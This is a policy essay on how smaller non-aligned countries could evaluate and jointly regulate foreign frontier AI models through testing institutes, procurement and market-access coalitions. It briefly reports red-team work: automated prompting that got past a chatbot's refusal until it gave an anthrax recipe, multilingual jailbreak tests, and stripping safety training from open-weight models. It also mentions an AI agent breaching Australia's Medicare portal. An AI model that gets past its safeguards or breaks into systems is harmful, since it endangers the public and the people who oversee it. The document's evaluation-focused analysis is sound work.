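A rule like the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, would be easy for companies to follow in the EU alone. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) explains that since 2 December nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU, and that victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. An app maker can block users in the EU and keep operating elsewhere, so an Indonesian victim would have to rely on Indonesian law.

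Countries outside the EU could use some of the paperwork if the EU made it easy to reuse. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary for every evaluation, recording the version tested, the evaluators' access, their methods and the hazards they covered. An Australian regulator could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough without repeating it. Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI, because countries with their own industry may prefer to build up local evaluators. Kenya would still need the developer or the Commission to hand over the summary.

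### Late releases and open-weight models

The EU's rules reach other countries only through models that companies sell in the EU. Slaughter and May expect that some providers may delay features in Europe or withhold whole products. Data protection offers a precedent. Arnal describes how British regulators quickly let Meta train its AI on users' public posts, while EU regulators took months to issue an opinion on much the same law.

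Indonesia could be worse off if a developer delayed a model's launch in Europe than if it delayed the launch in Indonesia. If the model launched in Jakarta in March and in Paris in September, Indonesians would use it for six months before the EU's duties applied to it, and those duties would never apply if it never launched in Europe. A developer might also meet every European requirement but choose not to offer the model in Kenya, where people would still be exposed to whatever others did with it.

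Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder still to cover. Users can retrain them, often cheaply, to stop refusing dangerous requests, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public. An Indonesian ministry that downloads such a model gets the original safety training, but a criminal can download the same model and remove that training.

An open licence does not exempt a developer from the EU's systemic-risk duties, but those duties may be hard to enforce. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that regulators cannot verify what open-source providers declare and that developers outside Europe face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the rules. The Commission's requests to Chinese companies will test this claim, at least for developers that want to do business in Europe.

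There is little sign that the Act has changed how most people share open models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, the largest platform for distributing AI models, and found just over 1,500 that mention the Act, or about 0.03 percent. Most of these records state who is responsible for compliance rather than how to comply, and some assign that responsibility to users. Mentions are a crude measure because a developer can comply without saying so, and the strictest duties apply to very few of these models. Still, somebody in Nairobi who downloads a model will rarely find anything on its page about whether it meets EU rules.

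### ISO/IEC standards in contracts

Technical standards can also enter a country through purchasing, without parliament passing a law. For example, if Kenya's health ministry wanted an AI system to sort patient records, it could require bidders to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks whether it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects problems. If the contract made the certificate a condition, a company that lost its certificate could lose the contract.

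Companies well beyond Europe have taken up the standard. Amazon's cloud business and the Indian outsourcing company Infosys obtained certificates in 2024, and Anthropic did in January 2025. This shows that big suppliers expect customers to ask for certification, but there is little public evidence on whether ministries in Nairobi or Jakarta do.

Customers can also pass on legal duties to their suppliers. The AI Act's rule on marking AI-generated content applies to companies that offer AI systems, not directly to those that only supply the underlying model. Slaughter and May report that companies offering AI systems now ask their model suppliers for marking tools. A Kenyan software company with users in the EU could ask its model supplier for the same tools, and its own European clients could ask the company for them.

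ISO/IEC 42001's main weakness for frontier safety is that it certifies how a company manages AI, not what a model can do. A developer could have excellent procedures and still release a model that helps with biological weapons, because the standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities. The certificate also does not prove compliance with EU law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that only separate European "harmonised" standards, once adopted, will create a legal presumption that a company complies. According to Christoph, the harmonised standards now being prepared mainly concern high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

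Unlike the Brussels effect, contracts give the buyer a right it can enforce. Kenya's health ministry could require its supplier to report any security incident within three days and to hand over a summary of the model's safety tests. That would protect the ministry but not a clinic that signed the supplier's standard terms. Small buyers can rarely change those terms, so several governments would probably have to buy together, or at least insist on the same clauses.

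## Who would test frontier models for countries that cannot?

A Kenyan ministry that obtains a summary of a model's safety tests still has to decide whether to believe it. Very few governments could check the result by repeating the tests. The UK AI Security Institute is among the best equipped, but it depends on developers' cooperation, which Washington briefly interfered with in September 2026. Most non-aligned countries would have to rely on somebody else's tests, and almost none of the public bodies that run them can make developers act on the results.

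### What an evaluation needs

Evaluators can influence a model's release only if they have access to the model beforehand. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. None documented access to the internal workings of a company's proprietary model or to an unreleased version of one, so their findings came after the developers had decided to release.

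Testing also takes skill and persistence. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. A less skilled team would have recorded the refusals and called the model safe. The institute pays up to £145,000 a year below its senior leadership, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. An institute in Nairobi would have much less money to recruit from the same small group of people.

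The results also need protection, because a record of the prompts that produced the recipe would help anyone trying to obtain it. The UK institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its Canadian counterpart recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive biological or cyber datasets and the details of successful attacks.

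Some tests cost almost nothing. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports one that ran on a consumer computer in about two hours. It put 75 harmful requests to a small open-weight Llama model in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, eight in Swahili, and 35 out of 375 across all five other languages. Another AI model judged the answers and may have made mistakes in those languages, so the exact rates are uncertain. A Kenyan university could already repeat this test. It would learn how often a small public model refuses, but not whether a frontier model could help a trained biologist build a weapon.

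Testing frontier models is much more expensive. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

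The Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre, does much of Singapore's work on AI safety. Singapore AISI, the country's safety institute, says a $50 million grant funds the centre, and The Edge Singapore reported that the money was for five years. If those are Singapore dollars, the grant is worth about £6 million a year, and it also has to pay for research on other trust technologies. Kenya's institute has no comparable public figure. The International Science Council (2026) notes that most Kenyan AI research depends on foreign grants and multinational companies, so a Kenyan evaluator could easily come to rely on money from a company whose model it tests.

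### The international network and its joint tests

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only Kenya and Singapore are non-aligned. China and India have their own institutes but are not members.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network had worked on measurement from the start, so dropping "safety" from its name was not necessarily a retreat.

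In the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. These cover school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, and none measures danger. The network explained that the teams recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers and how long an answer could be, so that members could compare their methods. Countries can't rely on each other's results without this comparison. If two competent teams get different scores because one allowed longer answers, a third country needs to know that before it uses either score.

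The second test, in early 2025, covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in each language. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. People and a third AI model then judged each answer.

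On average, the human judges found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against the trick prompts, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The AI judge often missed such answers across the languages, and it disagreed with the human judges on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers. Small differences between languages mean little, because most languages had only a few human judges and the published results come from one run per language.

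The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the test, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The United States did not take part. Kenya's section of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes three kinds of user: one who is openly malicious, one who means well but gives ambiguous or risky instructions, and one whose harmless request could do damage if the agent is careless.

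Kenya's part grew between the second and third tests. In the second, it judged the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, it built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which only one other member outside the lead group did. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in either test. The lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, although the AI judge in the earlier language test had agreed fairly well with the Kenyan judges. Automated judging that works for conversations may therefore not work for agents.

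Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya needs control over the tests as well as a place in them. They recommend that each member lead part of a test, receive computing power and model access directly, and be free to publish separately. Their criticism is persuasive about Kenya's independence, but it is unclear from the published records whether Kenya wanted to run the models. Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either, and both countries may have agreed to specialise in other tasks.

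The network's first two tests used models that anyone could already download, so other non-aligned countries cannot tell from them whether members would share access to an unreleased model.

### The July 2026 guidance

In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would publish best practice on evaluating AI models at the institutes' July meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institutes' network completed its first guidance in time for that meeting, in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the network, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to define what they want to measure, check that the benchmark measures it, bring out the model's best performance and compare automated grades with human ones.

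A new institute would find this guidance useful, but it leaves out the hardest tests: attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so a Kenyan evaluator could follow every step and still not know what score should keep a model out of the country's hospitals. It does not settle whether a cheaper test that uses less computing power counts as good practice, which is probably what a poor institute most needs to know. The members plan to work on agents next.

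### Four ways to get a model tested

A small state could test models itself, share an institute with its neighbours, accept another country's results or rely on an international body.

| Arrangement | What a small state must take on trust | Could it act on a bad result? |
|---|---|---|
| National institute | That the developer supplies the version it sells, and will supply the next one | Yes, at home, if the law gives someone the power |
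| Shared regional institute | The same, plus its partners' staff and priorities | Only if members agree beforehand what follows |
| Recognition of another country's results | The whole test, including anything left out of the summary | Yes, at home, if it hears in time |
| International body | The body's independence, and its access to American and Chinese models | Only through its own law, unless governments give the body powers |

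**A national institute** gives a country the most control, but that control is fragile, as Britain found. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked the two companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The UK regained access the following month, after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, asked whether the arrangement would last, said anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Kenya could not count on keeping access if a close US ally with the world's best-funded institute can lose it at the US government's request.

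A small national institute can do useful work with the same access as any customer. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more testing of the applications people actually use. Kenya, for example, could test a hospital's chatbot in Swahili without needing a developer to share an unreleased model, and foreign evaluators are unlikely to do that testing for it.

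**A shared regional institute** would spread the cost. Ten countries sharing a budget as large as the British institute's would pay £6.6 million each, roughly what Singapore's centre receives. The EU's AI Office is the closest working example, and it can order changes because EU law gives it that power. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have no equivalent AI law, so if a regional institute there found a dangerous flaw, each member could respond differently or not at all. Members would also compete over priorities. For example, an institute in Nairobi might test thoroughly in Swahili and neglect Hausa.

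**Recognising another country's results** is the cheapest arrangement. Kenya could require a developer to show that, for example, the British institute had tested its model. This would be mutual recognition in name only, because Kenya has few results to offer in return. Kenya would have to trust that the British team had tested the version sold in Kenya, with the same safeguards and in the languages Kenyans speak.

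Countries could use test results without seeing the secret details. Kenya, for example, wouldn't need the prompts that produced an anthrax recipe if it could ask for a certificate showing whether a model had passed. But the UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a strict certificate might exclude all of them and a lenient one would mean little. Countries would first have to agree on what counts as failing, which the network has not tried to define.

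**An international body** would give small states some say in what to test and could warn every member at once. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a body to oversee advanced AI with cyber capabilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The proposed body would set standards for containing models during tests and keep a register of serious security incidents. These measures would have helped in a case like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but they are narrower than testing every frontier model. A body that did the testing itself would need the United States and China to give it access, and Washington has rejected global controls.

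### Who can act on a bad result?

Most evaluators can only report what they find. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues studied, eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings. The UK institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

The institute does have influence, because it tells companies about the gaps it finds, and its red team's leader, Xander Davies, says the companies try to fix them and report back. That works while the companies want to cooperate. But if a developer disagrees with a finding and decides to release the model anyway, the institute has no formal power to stop it.

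A non-aligned government could not stop a release in California either, but it could refuse to buy the model or tell its banks and hospitals not to use it. Japan already uses its purchasing this way. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 guideline under which companies that sell generative AI to the Japanese government must meet testing requirements before release and again after a major update. Kenya could copy this without an institute of its own, as long as it had test results it trusted.

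### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers evidence that doesn't come from either superpower. Its 40 members come from every region and serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, independent science "available to every government", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

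The panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel's view that the institutions needed for independent assessments "remain embryonic". A gap like Britain's lead over Kenya is therefore less typical than a lack of expertise in both countries being compared.

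The panel reviews evidence about AI in general, in a scientific, not regulatory, role. It can help a ministry in Asunción understand which risks experts take seriously, but it can't tell the ministry whether to allow a model that comes out next month. Its fuller report is not expected until 2027, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes linking the panel with the network of institutes. This could give countries outside the network some influence over what it measures, though they would still depend on its members to run the tests.

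### Would they trust results from Washington or Beijing?

The American evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has mixed aims. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said the center would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for high-quality measurement. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that NIST's AI consortium, which has included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, will also promote the use of American AI. An Indonesian official could fully trust the center's scientists and still wonder whether it would publish a result that hurt American sales.

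China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing universities, laboratories and research institutes. Because it is outside the network, it has not had to compare its methods with those of members in the joint tests. Officials in Jakarta would have much the same doubts about its verdict on a Chinese model, and would find it harder to learn how the association reached that verdict.

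There is little direct evidence of how non-aligned governments would treat results from either country. They would have good reason to believe a finding that went against the tester's interests, such as an American report of a serious flaw in an American model. They would need outside confirmation of a clean result for a company from the tester's country, or a damning one for a foreign rival.

That confirmation is easier to get for Chinese models, because so many of them are open. If the US government called one dangerous, Singapore could download it and repeat the test, as long as the Americans had published their method. To test a closed American model, Singapore would need the developer's permission and perhaps the US government's. If Singapore tested the model alongside the Americans and neither found any danger, Indonesia would find the result much easier to believe.

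## Could a coalition of these countries impose standards on foreign developers?

A government with a test result it trusts can refuse to buy a model. One government's refusal will rarely change what a developer in California does, but several governments refusing together might. A coalition that included the EU could probably get American developers to accept an outside test. It would find it much harder to make them hold back a model that failed, because its members would have to do without the model themselves and withstand pressure from Washington. The two international statements of autumn 2026 leave these problems to later negotiations.

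### What the two calls contain

The Call for Control, in the version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

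The first demand asks companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company can bind only itself. A government would have to pass a law to make testing mandatory for the company's competitors, and the second demand doesn't call for one. A leader could therefore sign the Call without committing to any legislation.

The Paris Call goes into more detail and has companies among its signatories. In the Élysée text, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with technical standards that keep pace with the models. ABC Color reports that the evaluations will focus especially on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository. This may be the most useful promise for a ministry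 in Nairobi that has no evaluators, since the ministry could at least use the results to compare models.

The other commitments concern incidents and responsibility. Signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, build ways of shutting the models off, and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but have not yet done so. Clarification would matter to a country like Australia, whose Medicare portal an American company's agent broke into.

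| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | A common framework, with access for independent experts |
| Incidents | Shared reports | Early warnings and reports |
| New body | Explore one through the UN | Consider a cooperation mechanism |
| Risk thresholds | Mentioned but not set | None |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None |

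*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth. It also notes that the text has no shared risk limits, so signatories have not agreed on a level of danger at which a developer must not release a model. A developer could let outsiders test its model, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking its word. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

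The French presidency defends the text as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. This doesn't answer CeSIA's criticism, and the text is only modestly new, because it cites the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. A better defence is that once developers publish test results in a common format, a legislature can penalise a developer that publishes nothing, which is much easier than writing a testing regime from scratch.

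Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement will take years to negotiate while companies carry on. He says the EU and the United States could instead act now by enforcing existing EU law and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right that this would be faster, but his plan depends entirely on the EU and the United States, and a country like Kenya could only wait to see whether they used their powers.

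### Making market access conditional on a test

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal that Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr made in October 2026. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also jointly fund safety institutes, share testing facilities and set up common systems for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr hope that these countries will agree on a safety agenda and "red lines" as they prepare for the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

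This is the strongest of the current proposals because it includes the penalty that both calls lack. LaForge and Orr accept that agreement will be difficult, but cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as evidence that countries can act together. The ozone regime may be a closer precedent because its members restricted trade with outsiders, but the leading producers were members from the start.

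The coalition's members would first need to agree on a common test, including which models to test, who tests them and what counts as failing. Without a shared definition of failure, Japan might accept a model that India refused, and the developer would cite Japan's approval to the Indian government. No group of evaluators has yet agreed on a pass mark for dangerous capabilities. Britain and Canada have agreed to work on compatible standards that would help countries recognise each other's AI security practices, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), but they are very close allies with similar institutions.

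A coalition could postpone the argument about pass marks by starting with a simpler condition. Members would refuse any frontier model whose developer had not let approved outsiders test it and publish a summary of the results. Officials could check this without understanding the science. The condition would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but members would see the test summary before buying it.

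Members would also have to be willing to refuse a model. Most would need a new law to do this, because among the countries LaForge and Orr mention, only the EU's members and South Korea have binding safety rules for frontier developers. Refusal would be hardest when a model is a large improvement, which is also when testing is most needed. For example, if a developer skipped the test for a model far better than its rivals at finding security holes, Japanese banks would want it urgently, since criminals might soon have something similar.

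Developers could pressure the coalition by offering one member early access in return for approval, since the others would then worry about falling behind. As a partial remedy, each country could write its law to take effect only once countries with an agreed share of the market have passed the same law. No government would then have to go first, though any of them could still back out later.

The coalition must also choose whether to bar only the untested model or everything its developer sells. If it bars only the model, the developer can keep selling its older ones and loses just the extra revenue from the new one. Barring all products from a developer that releases an untested model anywhere would be a much bigger threat, but hospitals and ministries would lose tools they already depend on, so developers might reasonably doubt that any government would carry out the threat.

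Neither version easily covers models that are not for sale. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. For example, a rule about sales would not have covered the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal. A coalition could require safeguards for internal use as a condition of selling anything, but it would usually have to rely on the developer or a whistleblower to learn that something had gone wrong.

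### Can a country refuse an online service?

Countries can't stop a model at the border, because it arrives over the internet. It is easiest to start with large customers such as banks, hospitals and telephone companies, because regulators already supervise them and can tell them not to use a model. Inspectors can then check their contracts and invoices. Governments could also order banks and card companies to stop payments to the developer, and app stores to remove its app. Blocking the website comes last, because anyone can get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

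These measures would cost a developer money even if many individuals evaded them, because companies are unlikely to rely on an illegal subscription. They would do much less to keep dangerous people away from the model, since someone trying to make a pathogen has more reason than most to set up a VPN. Conditional market access therefore works mainly by changing what the developer does before release, and it offers little protection if the developer leaves the market.

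A coalition would have little control over open-weight models, because once people have copies there is no service to block. A Chinese developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Brazil also has little to lose there. To punish a developer after an attack, a government would also have to establish whose model the attackers used. A World Economic Forum report described in The Tribune's *Geopolitical conflicts, AI reshape global security; need “institutionalised” public-private cooperation* argues that doubts about who is responsible weaken deterrence, because governments don't know whom to punish.

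### How much of the market would it control?

Developers' revenue in each country would be the best measure of a coalition's leverage. The table uses economic output as a rough substitute for revenue, and population as a rough substitute for the number of potential users. Both are based on approximate 2024 figures and shown as shares of the world total excluding China, where the leading American developers do not offer their models. The first row covers the countries LaForge and Orr mention and counts the whole EU. The seven non-aligned countries in the last row are India, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan.

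| Coalition | Share of output | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU | 34% | 35% |
| The same without India | 30% | 13% |
| The same without the EU | 13% | 28% |
| The same without either | 9% | 7% |
| The EU alone | 21% | 7% |
| Seven non-aligned countries | 9% | 27% |

The full coalition's economy is slightly larger than that of the United States. Without the EU, it would be less than half as large. Losing India would remove more than half of the coalition's people but little of its present spending power. The EU's absence would matter far more to a developer that needs revenue now, while India's would matter more to one counting on future growth. These figures may overstate the coalition's leverage, because American businesses probably spend more of their income on AI than businesses elsewhere.

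The leverage a coalition needs depends on what it demands. If a developer earned $50 billion a year outside China, spread in proportion to economic output, the full coalition would account for $17 billion of that and the seven non-aligned countries for about $4 billion. An outside test costs far less than either amount, given that Britain's whole testing institute has an annual budget of about £66 million. So even the seven could make the test worth taking if the developer believed they would otherwise refuse its models.

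Suppose the model fails, and fixing it would delay the worldwide release at a cost of $10 billion. The revenue at stake in the full coalition could still outweigh that cost. So could the revenue at stake without India, since the remaining members account for $15 billion. Without the EU, the coalition would account for less than $7 billion, and the developer would do better to leave its markets. The example assumes that the coalition bars everything the developer sells. It also counts revenue rather than profit, so the real threat would be smaller.

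The EU is therefore close to indispensable, but it needs the others less. Its law already lets it remove a model from its market, and it would not want to weaken that law to suit new partners. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the list of participants at the Paris meeting included no official EU representative. Still, partners would help the EU too. A developer willing to delay its launch in Europe might hesitate to delay it in Europe, India and Japan at once, and the US government would find it harder to portray the rule as a European attack on American companies.

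### What if Washington retaliates?

The US government has already rejected global controls on AI. If a coalition refused American models, it could put tariffs on the members' other exports, restrict their supply of chips or cut off access to further models. The members could not quickly replace what they lost. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent.

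Cutting off the whole coalition would also deprive American developers of the third of the market they had feared losing. Punishing one member would do them much less harm. Washington could put tariffs on South African cars, for example, and leave India and the EU alone, in the hope that the other members would back down. A coalition with no way to respond would probably lose its members one at a time.

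Coalition members could agree in advance to respond together if one of them is penalised. The EU has had a legal instrument for answering economic coercion since 2023, and the Netherlands can restrict the supply of chipmaking machines. But South Korea, which relies on American troops for its defence, seems very unlikely to start a trade dispute with the United States on behalf of South Africa. A fund to compensate the targeted country would be less demanding for the other members, as would a promise to keep that country's hospitals and banks supplied with alternative AI models and cloud computing.

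American companies might also lobby against retaliation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, which lists a clear and predictable regulatory framework among its points of agreement. A company that expects its models to be tested somewhere would also prefer one shared test to six separate ones. Google and Meta did not sign and may prefer that the US government oppose shared standards altogether. The US response would depend heavily on which companies the White House listened to.

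### Preparing at home instead

The analyst Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers do better to govern how people use AI. He doubts that they can constrain frontier development at all, and thinks they should prepare for its effects at home. The distribution of computing power supports his view, as does the difficulty of refusing a model that a country's own banks want. A small ministry also has to choose between negotiating a common test and planning for job losses at home, because the same AI specialist cannot do both at once.

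LaForge and Orr in effect reply that buyers have power even if they build nothing. The EU offers some evidence for this. American developers have answered the European Commission's questions about their safety practices, and Anthropic watermarked its models' text worldwide because of a European rule. In both cases, though, the request came from the richest market outside the United States and was fairly easy to meet. Leicht is probably right about Kenya acting alone, and about any group without the EU that tries to stop a profitable release. His argument is weaker against a demand for testing and disclosure, which would be a small burden on developers.

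Preparing at home also depends on information that only developers have. Australia could do nothing about the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. If a coalition obtained faster warnings, each member's own preparations would be more useful. Governments can therefore pursue both approaches, although they would have to divide their staff between the two.

### Does coordination have to wait for a crisis?

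Chatham House expects real coordination only after a crisis, and the events of 2026 fit this view fairly well. After agents had broken into real systems, more than twenty leaders and ministers signed the Call for Control, which cites such break-ins as a reason to act. The harm had been limited, and so was the response, since no signatory took on a duty. At a press conference in November, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the absence of global governance an enormous risk, but the aim he described was modest. He said that cooperation should "at a minimum" develop ways of monitoring AI and share lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. He had discussed a possible framework with China's president, Xi Jinping.

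A worse accident might produce stronger rules, but it could also produce bad ones. When the US government became worried about an Anthropic model in June, it acted alone and cut off users everywhere within hours. Governments under such pressure tend to use whatever powers and texts they already have. A coalition with a test, a list of trusted evaluators and a draft law ready would be more likely to be heard than one with only a statement.

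The location of the crisis would matter as well. An attack that shut down American hospitals could change US policy very quickly, but a similar attack in Nairobi might not, and Kenya would then need partners who had already promised to respond. This gives non-aligned countries a strong reason to secure such promises before a crisis.

### Building a model together

Some researchers would rather these countries build their own frontier models than try to control foreign ones. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) argues that a mid-sized economy has two bad options. If it adopts foreign frontier systems, the supplier's government may withhold the best capabilities, and the country has no control over the values its systems embody. If it limits adoption, it risks falling irreversibly behind, economically and militarily. As a third option, the memo proposes that a group of "AI bridge powers" pool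 computing, energy, talent and data, and develop competitive models as a multinational partnership.

The Paris Peace Forum made a similar proposal in its blueprint the year before and considered it feasible. It counted more than €20 billion of coordinated computing capacity in the EU's existing "AI Factories" and planned "Gigafactories". The partners would still start far behind the United States, which has about fifteen times the EU's computing capacity by the blueprint's figures. Governments are also funding national developers, and may be reluctant to merge them into a shared one. Canada, for example, announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere in the autumn of 2026, according to Global News.

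A pooled model of its own would strengthen a coalition's threat to refuse foreign models, even if it didn't match the best American model in everything. If it were almost as good, Japanese banks could use it instead, and Washington could do less damage by cutting off supply.

It would also change what the members want. They now buy AI products, so they would mostly benefit from strict testing of other people's. As developers, they would face delays and costs from testing, and might start to ask for exemptions. The world would have one more frontier developer under the same pressure to catch up as the rest. Poorer countries would have little to contribute besides energy and data, so Kenya could end up depending on a European-led consortium rather than an American company, which might be an improvement, depending on the terms.

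### Do allies and non-aligned countries want the same thing?

American allies would supply most of the coalition's economic weight, but several of them have shown little interest in imposing requirements on developers. The UK's AI Security Institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements for frontier developers and wants to work with industry on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. A common refusal also requires states to take the same approach. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported.

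Canada is more enthusiastic in public. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country was advocating regulation alongside its partners. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading those efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Canada also relies on channels that non-aligned countries cannot use. Under their partnership, Canada and Britain will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. If the allies already get serious warnings that way, they have less need of a wider system and may be reluctant to share their best information through one.

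Non-aligned governments have asked for other things. India wants freedom to develop its own models, Brazil wants digital sovereignty, and Kenya would gain from trusted evaluation and shared incident reports. Some would be wary of a condition for market access written mostly in Europe, especially if its threshold exempted a developer such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere but covered a future Indian competitor. They might suspect the allies of using safety standards to protect their own companies.

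The two groups' interests are closest on incident reporting. Carney has said that governments should aim at least to share lessons from incidents, and Singapore has offered a pilot scheme. India could take part without accepting any limit on its own models. The allies would have to share some of what they now tell only each other, but no country would have to refuse a model or provoke a trade dispute. Members could later agree on a common test if the reports showed that they faced the same failures.

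## Which countries could weaken the standards by staying out?

Most countries could refuse a shared standard for frontier AI without weakening it much, because they neither train frontier models nor host the companies that do. The main exceptions are the United States and China. A few countries with very large data centres could also weaken the standard by refusing it, depending on whether the United States and China support it.

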